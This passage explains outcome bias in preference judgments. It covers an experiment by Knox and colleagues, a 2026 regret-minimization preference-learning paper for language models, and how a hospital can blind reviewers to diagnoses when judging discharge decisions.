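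The result is relevant to medicine but not conclusive, because nothing on the grid happened by chance. People considered where a clip left the van as well as what the van had earned, but the experiment could not test whether they would forgive a good decision with an unlucky result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how they are asked.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) later applied the idea to chatbots and mathematical reasoning. Its method mostly beat DPO, a standard way of training on preferences, but had mixed results against KTO, another method. The preferences were synthetic or came from checking mathematical answers, so the study adds no evidence about human judges.

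A hospital can test its reviewers by showing the same decisions to two random groups and telling only one group the diagnosis. If approval depends on the diagnosis, the reviewers are judging decisions by their results. Ordinary review meetings can make this worse. Of every 100 patients sent home with a 0.1 probability of illness, ten are ill. If a meeting discusses only those ten, every decision looks wrong, and the doctors may keep asking for a lower threshold even if the current one is right.

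The remedy is to hide the diagnosis when asking about values and to tell reviewers that they are judging the decision. Their answers then don't show who was ill, so the programme has to collect diagnoses separately and use them as labels for estimating the case probabilities.

If the comparisons still fail the checks, the programme can drop them and return to labels. It would then calibrate its model on diagnoses, and the hospital would openly set a cost ratio. This is expensive because calibration near the threshold can take hundreds of biopsies, and the hospital has to defend the ratio it chose.
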